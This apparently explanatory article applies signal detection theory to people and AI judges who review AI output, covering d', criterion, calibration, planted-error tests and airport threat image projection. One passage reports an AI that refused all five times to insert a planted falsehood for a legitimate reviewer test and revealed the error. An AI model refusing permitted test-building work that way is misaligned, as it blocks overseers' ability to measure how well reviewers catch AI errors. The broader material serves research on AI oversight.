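# Measuring and Training Reviewers of AI Output with Signal Detection Methods

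## What a reviewer of AI output can get right and wrong

A reviewer of AI output is a person, or another AI model, who decides whether to accept or reject something an AI system has produced. Programmers review generated code, radiologists review flagged scans, and companies increasingly use one language model to audit another. The law sometimes requires such a check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that people must oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces this duty to the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

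A single accuracy figure describes reviewers' mistakes badly. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, describes them better. As Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory's main point is that accuracy mixes how well someone can tell two states of the world apart with how readily that person says "yes". For a reviewer, the two states are a flawed output and a sound one, and "yes" means "reject".

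### The four outcomes

The AI's error is the signal that the reviewer tries to detect. Each decision then ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The other two rates in the table follow from these, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct acceptances is 1 − F.

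Some of the vocabulary can mislead. Textbooks call the bottom-right cell a "correct rejection" because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present, but in that cell the reviewer has accepted the output. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, as Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory*, but here it means d', defined below. Studies also differ in what they count as the signal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats correcting an unsupported statement as a hit and changing a true one as a false alarm, which matches the table. Other studies count a hit when a participant spots something the AI was meant to find, so in those studies "readier to say yes" can mean readier to agree with the AI.

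A test of reviewers needs both flawed and sound outputs. Wixted gives the example of a memory test that shows people only faces they have studied. Someone who answers "yes" every time scores 100%, even with no memory of the faces. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100% on a test with only flawed outputs.

The problem occurs in real experiments. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that got steadily worse. In the last of four blocks, every AI recommendation was wrong. Participants classified 58% of those cases correctly. Because there were only two possible answers, every correct answer contradicted the AI, so 58% was also their hit rate. But the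 block contained no correct recommendations, so false alarms were impossible, and a participant who contradicted the AI every time would have scored 100%.

### Two curves and two numbers

Suppose a reviewer's impression of how flawed an output looks is a single number. Some sound outputs look odd, and some flawed ones look fine. Across many outputs, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and another, further to the right, for flawed ones. The reviewer has to choose a cutoff and reject every output that scores above it. Because the curves overlap, no cutoff avoids both misses and false alarms.

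Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line, measured from the point midway between the curves. Both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have it built in (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

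The formulas follow from placing zero midway between the centres of the two curves, each of which has a standard deviation of 1. The sound curve is then centred at −d'/2 and the flawed curve at +d'/2. The hit rate is the area under the flawed curve to the right of c, so z(H) = d'/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the area under the sound curve to the right of c, so z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

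If c is negative, the line lies left of the midpoint and the reviewer rejects on slight evidence, while a reviewer with a positive c rejects only on strong evidence. A general lean in either direction is called response bias.

For example, Reviewer A rejects 90% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones, while Reviewer B rejects 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. For A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d' is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c is −½(1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51. B has the same d', but its c is +0.51.

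| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy when 50% of outputs are flawed | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy when 5% of outputs are flawed | 61.5% | 88.5% |

A and B are equally able, and they have the same accuracy on a test where half the outputs are flawed. But A rejects more outputs than B, so their accuracy differs when prevalence (the share of outputs that are flawed) changes. Among 1,000 outputs with 50 flawed ones, A catches 45 and wrongly rejects 380 sound outputs, while B catches 30 and wrongly rejects 95. B's accuracy is now 27 points higher, although neither reviewer's skill has changed. The higher accuracy doesn't make B the better choice, because accepting all 1,000 outputs unread would be 95% accurate, which is higher than either reviewer. Where a reviewer should draw the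 line between accepting and rejecting depends on prevalence and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

AI reviewers can differ in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations contained a planted error, and the review that exposed it was always visible. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending system gave about its own checking. When it gave no description, the reviewing models had a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. With a detailed description, these rates rose to 100% and 60%. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had become more inclined to report errors, with no loss in their ability to tell flawed recommendations from sound ones.

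The false alarms clearly show the shift towards rejection. The steady d' (2.42 without a description, 2.66 with a detailed one) is less certain because it depends on about four judgements. In each condition, the models judged flawed recommendations roughly 285 times. They missed the flaw about four times without a description and never with a detailed one. When the hit rate is near 100%, such small changes have a large effect on z(H). If the models had also missed four flaws with a detailed description, d' would have fallen to about 1.9, which would have suggested some loss of ability as well.

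People's criteria can also move when they see AI advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of participants working alone, depending on what came with the recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The "signal" in this study was the theme, not an AI error, so the results don't show how ready people are to reject AI output.

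The two formulas fail when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%, because those rates have no finite z. This often happens when a test contains few errors. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. If they are not, the d' computed from a single pair of rates can change when only the criterion has moved.

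A reviewer's d' also depends on the kind of material they review. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people checking matches proposed by face-recognition software had lower sensitivity at settings where the software had a higher false-match rate.

### Knowing when one is right

Psychologists call a reviewer's decision about whether an output is flawed a first-order judgement. The reviewer can also judge whether that decision is right, usually by rating their confidence in it, and this is a second-order judgement. Judging one's own judgements is called metacognition. It is useful in review work because an organisation that can trust its reviewers' doubts can send the doubtful cases to someone else.

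Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table much like the one above, with right and wrong decisions in the rows and high and low confidence in the columns. They separate two properties that people often conflate when they talk about "overconfidence". Metacognitive bias is a general tendency towards high or low confidence, regardless of accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. A timid reviewer who is "fairly sure" when right and "not at all sure" when wrong has low confidence overall but good metacognitive sensitivity. A reviewer who is certain of everything has no metacognitive sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong.

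The simplest measures are averages. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) measures metacognitive bias as mean confidence over all decisions. His measures of metacognitive ability include the difference between mean confidence on correct decisions and mean confidence on wrong ones.

The models tested by Chen and colleagues differed widely in how much less confident they were when they wrongly rejected a sound recommendation than when they correctly accepted one. Mean confidence for qwen3-next-80b was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. For gemma-3-27b the figures were 75.6 and 91.3. A rule such as "send anything below 85 to a person" could therefore catch many of gemma's false alarms but few of qwen's. However, because the comparison is between rejections and acceptances,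 some of gemma's gap may come from lower confidence in all its rejections, including correct ones.

A reviewer's confidence can also change while their skill stays the same. In the heart-sound experiment, half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Their confidence in these unaided answers declined over the four blocks, but their accuracy did not. This is a shift in metacognitive bias, and it happened while the AI was failing.

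Metacognitive sensitivity depends partly on first-order skill. A reviewer who is guessing cannot tell correct decisions from incorrect ones, because the correct ones are correct only by chance. Meta-d' is designed to account for this, so that reviewers of unequal skill can be compared fairly. It is the d' that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the reviewer's metacognition were ideal.

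### Calibration and the Brier score

If reviewers state their confidence as a probability, they can be checked for calibration, which is the agreement between those probabilities and how often their judgements are right. A well-calibrated reviewer is right in about 80% of the decisions they claim to be 80% sure of. Calibration requires more than an average confidence that matches overall accuracy. A reviewer who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones can have a matching average and still be badly calibrated.

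The standard score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared distance between what someone stated and what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The event can be first-order ("this output is flawed") or second-order ("my decision is right"). Lower scores are better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) notes that forecasters can only worsen their expected score by stating something other than their real estimate, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

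Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Calibration error (Siegert calls it "reliability") is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when the reviewer stated it. Resolution measures how far those frequencies are from the event's overall frequency, and it is high when a reviewer gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the event's overall frequency, q. It equals q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so raw Brier scores from tests with different prevalence are not comparable.

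In a small example, 20 of 100 outputs are flawed. A reviewer with some ability to tell which ones sorts the outputs into 80 that look fine, of which 8 are flawed, and 20 that look suspicious, of which 12 are flawed. The uncertainty term is 0.16 however the reviewer sorts them.

| Stated probability that the output is flawed | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
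| 10% for the 80, 60% for the 20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 0% for the 80, 90% for the 20 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.146 |

The top row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which outputs to reject. The bottom row sorts the outputs exactly as well as the middle one, but its numbers are too extreme. The reviewer can correct this without getting better at spotting errors, by saying 10% instead of 0% and 60% instead of 90%. Adjusting the numbers this way can't fix poor resolution.

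Miscalibration at a single probability can outweigh everything a forecaster gets right elsewhere. Siegert describes a hypothetical forecaster who uses six probabilities equally often and is exactly right about five of them, but says 100% when the true chance is 55%. This forecaster does worse than someone who always says 30%, the average.

Calibration also depends on the prevalence of flaws in the outputs being reviewed. Suppose reviewers A and B both learn, on a test with half the outputs flawed, that they are right 75% of the time, and so report 75% confidence in every decision. They are perfectly calibrated on that test. If prevalence falls to 5% and both keep judging and reporting confidence as before, A is right 61.5% of the time and is overconfident, while B is right 88.5% of the time and is underconfident.

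### From psychophysics to human oversight

The underlying idea dates from 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels, varies randomly each time, so a person's mistakes can be used to measure how well they tell two weights apart. Modern signal detection theory emerged in the early 1950s and drew on statistical decision theory and engineers' work with signals in noisy channels. David Green and John Swets set it out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), still the classic text. Researchers have since applied it to baggage screening and reading medical images. Both tasks are much like reviewing AI output, because someone searches a stream of mostly harmless items for the few that matter.

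Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight can only work if people reliably detect errors, so researchers should ask how the task, the system and the person affect overseers' sensitivity and response bias.

Langer and colleagues use "errors" to mean unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They acknowledge that this means someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A hiring model's shortlist might be fair by the standard that equally qualified applicants should get equal treatment, but unfair by the standard that groups should have equal success rates. Rejecting it would be a false alarm by the first standard and a hit by the second, so the reviewer's d' would depend on which standard the test's designers had picked.

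Langer and colleagues also distinguish detecting an error from acting on it, and hold that effective oversight needs both. Gaube and colleagues, who include Langer and Baum, spell out what each involves. Detection requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action is feasible in the circumstances. The measures d' and c concern only detection, so a reviewer with an excellent d' still prevents no harm if they have no power to stop a faulty output.

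In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the participants who had first answered alone were right in only 52% of cases after seeing wrong advice from the AI, which was below their unaided accuracy. Some of them must have had the correct answer and given it up. They could overrule the AI with a single response, so lack of authority cannot explain this. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

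## Building a review test with known errors

Calculating d' or c requires knowing which outputs were flawed, and people rarely find that out in ordinary review work. The designers of a review test know in advance because they take real outputs, establish which are sound, and add some with known errors. They then record how reviewers judge each output.

### Choosing outputs and settling which are sound

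The outputs should come from the work the reviewers do, because d' depends on the material. AI reviewers must not have seen the originals in training. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the knowledge cut-off of every model used.

Establishing which outputs are sound can be hard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wanted to test language models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. They audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, and every note differed from its transcript on something material. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If the test had treated these notes as correct, a reviewer who rightly objected to one would have scored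 a false alarm. The researchers listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match, but 17 of the repaired notes still failed their strictest check.

The answer also depends on what counts as an error. A companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), had AI models judge whether possible errors in AI-written notes were real. It tested 1,295 of these candidates with the same model and evidence but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A physician who later checked a sample without knowing the verdicts upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors, but also thought all nine dismissed candidates were real failures.

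Test designers should write down their standard before anyone takes the test, and have experts apply it without knowing the intended answers. If the experts disagree about an item, it is safest to leave it out of the score. However, disputed items are often the hard ones, so leaving them out makes the test easier than the job.

### Planting errors

Designers can collect errors that the AI made or plant their own. Natural errors are realistic, but a collection includes only those that somebody noticed, so the best-hidden ones are missing. With planted errors, designers can choose the type and size.

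Planted errors are often too crude. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers. His first set was so basic that the AI models had no trouble with it. To make the test harder, he also had to delete information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions.

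Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has nothing to look at. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling case that the draft never mentions, which the lawyer can find only by redoing the research. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed. Across eight reviewer designs, the flawed note got the worse score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. People may not share this weakness. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors of each kind.

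A test containing only inserted mistakes could thus make an AI reviewer look much better than it is. But omissions are hard to create. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every mention of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Someone therefore has to check each planted error.

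Varying the severity of the errors also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues used three grades of severity, so a citation error could range from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. They planted at most four errors in each copy of a paper, to keep it close to a real one. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An overall hit rate therefore depends on the mix of planted errors, and both Zubeldia and colleagues and Litvak acknowledge that nobody knows how closely that mix matches the errors in real papers.

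### Why sound items matter

Litvak's test did not measure false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. GPT-5.5 may be much better at finding errors, or it may just flag more passages. We can't tell which from the hit rates. We can't tell from the comments either, because nobody had catalogued the original papers' flaws, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be correct.

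An experiment by Fox and colleagues shows that the hit rate alone can be misleading. They gave an AI reviewer 300 clinical texts that physicians had already labelled, about half of them containing an error. Adding an instruction to check for completeness raised the hit rate from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. The reviewer's ability to separate flawed texts from sound ones hardly changed.

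Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this problem by also having each system review an unaltered copy of every paper. Since a published paper can contain real mistakes, they checked whether each definite complaint about these copies was justified before calling it a false alarm. Another option is to check what a reviewer flags in ordinary material. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in AI papers, people examined 316 possible mistakes flagged by an AI checker and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. That figure is useful, but the remaining 17% is not the false-alarm rate, because the calculation leaves out the sound passages that the checker correctly left alone. The share confirmed would also fall if the papers contained fewer errors.

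Some of the sound items should look wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends putting true but surprising statements, such as a correct but unusual drug dose, next to the errors. Otherwise a reviewer can do well by rejecting anything odd. Designers should also make harmless edits to some sound items, so that a change of style doesn't give the flawed ones away.

### The share of errors, secrecy and working conditions

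If 5% of outputs are flawed in normal work, a reviewer has to read 1,000 to see 50 flawed ones. A test in which half the items are flawed needs only 100. Such a test estimates d' efficiently, but the criterion it gives may not apply at work, because people reject less readily when errors are rare. To measure how many errors reviewers miss in normal work, designers have to plant errors at close to the normal rate and wait longer for the results.

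Reviewers who know that an item is a test will probably check it more carefully than usual. It is fair to tell them that tests take place, but they should not know which items are tests. The AI that produces the material can also reveal a test item. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a work-sample test, in which candidates do real work, in this case checking an AI's draft. The designers first asked the AI to state a falsehood in the draft. It refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They now use code to insert errors after the AI has replied.

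If reviewers can use AI during the test, the designers must find out what the AI can do alone. In the same project, the AI corrected every planted error in 15 out of 15 runs when it had both the draft and the source. An item like that cannot measure the reviewer's ability. The paper defines an item's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as pasting the task into the AI. With a floor of g, an item of medium difficulty for the candidate keeps a fraction (1 − g)/(1 + g) of its information about that person's ability, or one third when g is 50%. If the AI fails five runs out of five, the designers can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 45%. They need 29 straight failures to be equally confident that it is below 10%. So far the designers have tried this framework only on simulated candidates.

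The test should also give reviewers the same time and tools they will have on the job. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked draft financial briefs against company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught none of the flawed drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The 48% hit rate therefore applies to this reviewer only when it has three lookups.

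### What to record

For each item, reviewers should first decide whether to accept or reject the output and then say how confident they are. A six-point scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly flawed" captures both. Reviewers who reject an output should also say what is wrong with it. If a report has a wrong total and a reviewer rejects it because of a correct date, a simple count would record a hit even though the reviewer missed the error. Both Litvak and Zubeldia et al. used AI judges to check that a reviewer's complaint matched the planted error.

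### From counts to d'

The usual fix for rates of 0% and 100% goes by the name of the log-linear correction:

$$H' = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{N_{\text{flawed}} + 1}, \qquad F' = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{N_{\text{sound}} + 1}$$

The correction should apply to every reviewer, including those without extreme rates, so that all the scores are comparable. It makes little difference to Reviewer A, who rejects 90% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones. On a test with 50 of each, A's d' falls from 1.53 to 1.49. But when a reviewer catches every error, the corrected score depends heavily on the number of errors in the test. If that reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 of 50 sound items, the corrected d' is 2.93 with 10 errors and 3.57 with 50. A perfect hit rate therefore mostly means that the errors were too easy or too few.

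Even without extreme rates, d' from a short test is imprecise. Its approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d') \approx \frac{H(1-H)}{N_{\text{flawed}}\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{N_{\text{sound}}\,\phi(z(F))^2}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first term starts from the ordinary variance of a proportion, H(1 − H)/N. Turning H into z(H) magnifies small changes by a factor of 1/φ(z(H)), and variances grow by the square of that factor. The second term does the same for false alarms.

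For A, φ(z(H)) is 0.175 and φ(z(F)) is 0.386. With 50 items of each kind, the variance is 0.058 + 0.032 = 0.090, and the standard error is its square root, 0.30.

| Flawed items | Sound items | Standard error of A's d' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.94 to 2.12 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 2.65 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.54 | 0.47 to 2.60 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 1.24 to 1.83 |

If the test has only 10 flawed items, A's true ability could be anything from poor to excellent, and adding hundreds of sound items barely narrows that range. Comparing two reviewers is even harder. If two reviewers like A each take a test with 50 flawed and 50 sound items, their d' values have to differ by about 0.83 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A test of this size can identify a very weak reviewer, but it can't rank the members of a competent team.

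### When one pair of rates is not enough

The formula for d' is valid only if the sound and flawed bell curves are equally wide, but the flawed one may well be wider, since some errors are glaring and others are almost invisible. Suppose the sound curve has a standard deviation of 1, and the flawed curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 and is centred 2 units further right. A reviewer who rejects everything more than 0.5 units above the centre of the sound curve has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, so d' is 1.5. If the same reviewer raises the cutoff to 2 units, the rates fall to 50% and 2.3% but d' rises to 2.0, so the reviewer appears to have improved after only becoming more reluctant to reject.

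Confidence ratings can reveal this. With a six-point scale, the analyst can count only "certainly flawed" as a rejection, then the top two ratings, and so on, which gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how a reviewer's hit rate rises as they accept more false alarms. *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003), an article on airport screening, recommended such curves for identifying screeners who both find forbidden objects and recognise harmless bags.

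If both bell curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed curve. A slope near 1 means that d' is safe to use. Otherwise a better measure is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\,[z(H) - s\,z(F)]$$

In the example, s is 0.67, and d_a is 1.57 at both cutoffs. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is another option and doesn't require normal curves. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

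A full curve matters most when the reviewers or conditions being compared have very different false-alarm rates. If the rates are similar, unequal widths are unlikely to change which reviewer scores higher.

### Experts facing planted errors

EduPanel is a system of three AI agents that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. To see whether experts would notice its mistakes, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 videos, first on their own and then with the AI's scores and reasons shown. In the second round, the experts also rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could revise their own scores.

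The researchers altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. Eight of the altered scores failed a validity check because the right answer was unclear or depended on knowledge from outside the video. The researchers compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of a reference score.

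The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores, and the AUC was 0.77. If agreement of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. For the group as a whole, d' was about 1.1 and c was about +0.7, so the experts missed errors partly because they were reluctant to reject scores. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly rejected 29% of the correct scores.

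The experts caught larger errors more often. They found 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The design cannot really show what Dong and colleagues conclude, that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it, because an expert who had already rated the video alone and then spotted a bad AI score had good reason to keep their own rating. A more informative result is that, where the AI's score was a planted error, only 17% of the revised ratings moved towards it, or about 11 of the 312 ratings.

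One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have favoured the AI. But the AUC was 0.77 or 0.78 under four other rules based only on the experts' unaided ratings.

### Items are a sample too

The 26 planted errors represent all the errors that EduPanel might make, just as the 12 experts represent other experts. An analysis that ignores this will understate the uncertainty in its results. Suppose 200 reviewers each judge the same 10 flawed outputs and catch 60% of them overall. Treating the 2,000 judgements as independent gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But if some errors are much easier to catch than others, and the hit rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of 10 errors alone contributes a standard error of 8 points. Reducing that contribution requires adding more errors to the test rather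 than more reviewers.

The usual solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much reviewers differ and how much items differ. A simpler one is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The bootstrap should draw whole documents, because errors in the same document are affected by the same difficulties. Zubeldia and colleagues resampled papers. Dong and colleagues resampled videos and got a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.80 for the AUC. Their interval accounts for variation in the choice of videos but not in the choice of experts, and 12 videos is a small sample for a bootstrap.

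A live AI adds another source of variation, because it may give each reviewer a different draft. Designers who want to compare reviewers should show everyone the same saved outputs.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have tested security screeners with planted items for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. One reason is that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of the fakes must get more training.

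Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, found that scores for individuals needed a lot of pooled data and a large, representative library of threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) later estimated how much data was needed. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, they analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough first indication, took about 100 planted threats per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener.

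Most review teams would find those numbers hard to reach. This airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so it took about 3,400 bags to include 100 threats. At that rate, someone who reviews 30 AI outputs a day would need more than 110 working days to see 100 test items.

The test also became less informative as scores rose. By the last half-year, the average hit rate was above 90%, screeners' scores differed less, and reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 planted threats instead of 93. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the stock images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Reviewers may likewise recognise errors if a company uses the same ones to test them before and after training.

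Screeners who scored higher on planted threats were also more likely to catch real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds that a screener caught the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in the screener's score on planted threats. But screeners caught 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images.

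Poor realism is a likely reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Errors planted in AI outputs probably also need to be placed where real ones could plausibly occur.

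Even this large programme has mostly measured only hits. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did count the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained items such as oversized bottles of liquid, so many of these rejections were not false alarms. The researchers therefore could not calculate d' or c. Where screeners can't see the real bag, airports can avoid this problem by mixing in prepared images of whole bags, some with threats and some without.

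The results are also useful only if someone analyses them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had not submitted their test data for 2009 to 2014 as required. Reasons included incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, told the auditors they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends that could guide training.

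## Setting the threshold for rejecting an output

A reviewer whose measured criterion is +0.5 may be rejecting too many outputs or too few. We can tell which by comparing +0.5 with the best criterion, which is calculated from prevalence and the harm that each kind of mistake does.

### The best criterion

Suppose a reviewer looks at an output and forms an impression, x, of how flawed it seems. Accepting the output risks a miss, so its expected cost is the probability that the output is flawed, given x, times the cost of a miss. Rejecting it risks a false alarm, so its expected cost is the probability that the output is sound times the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should reject when accepting would cost more on average:

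$$P(\text{flawed} \mid x)\, C_{\text{miss}} > P(\text{sound} \mid x)\, C_{\text{FA}}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the output is flawed is proportional to the prevalence, p, times the height of the flawed curve at x. The probability that it is sound is proportional to 1 − p times the height of the sound curve. Substituting these and rearranging gives

$$\frac{f_{\text{flawed}}(x)}{f_{\text{sound}}(x)} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} = \beta^*$$

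The left side is the likelihood ratio, how many times more often a flawed output gives this impression than a sound one. The reviewer should reject the output when this ratio exceeds β*.

To turn β* into a position on the reviewer's scale, take two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −d'/2 and +d'/2. The ratio of their heights at x is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}$$

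because the squared terms cancel. The reviewer should therefore reject when d'x is greater than ln β*, which puts the best criterion at

$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

The costs of a miss and a false alarm should each cover the whole difference between a right and a wrong decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a fuller formula that adds the value of a hit to the cost of a miss, and the value of a correct acceptance to the cost of a false alarm.

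Reviewers A and B above each have a d' of 1.53. At a prevalence of 5%, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β* is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and c* is 2.94/1.53 = 1.92. At this optimal threshold, either reviewer would catch about 12% of errors and wrongly reject 0.4% of sound outputs. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β* falls to 0.95 and c* to −0.03. The same reviewer should then catch about 79% of errors and wrongly reject 23% of sound outputs.

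The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed. A false alarm costs 1 unit.

| Policy | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion for equal costs | 6 | 3 | 47 | 883 |
| Best criterion when a miss costs 20 | 39 | 221 | 232 | 441 |
| Reviewer A | 45 | 380 | 385 | 480 |
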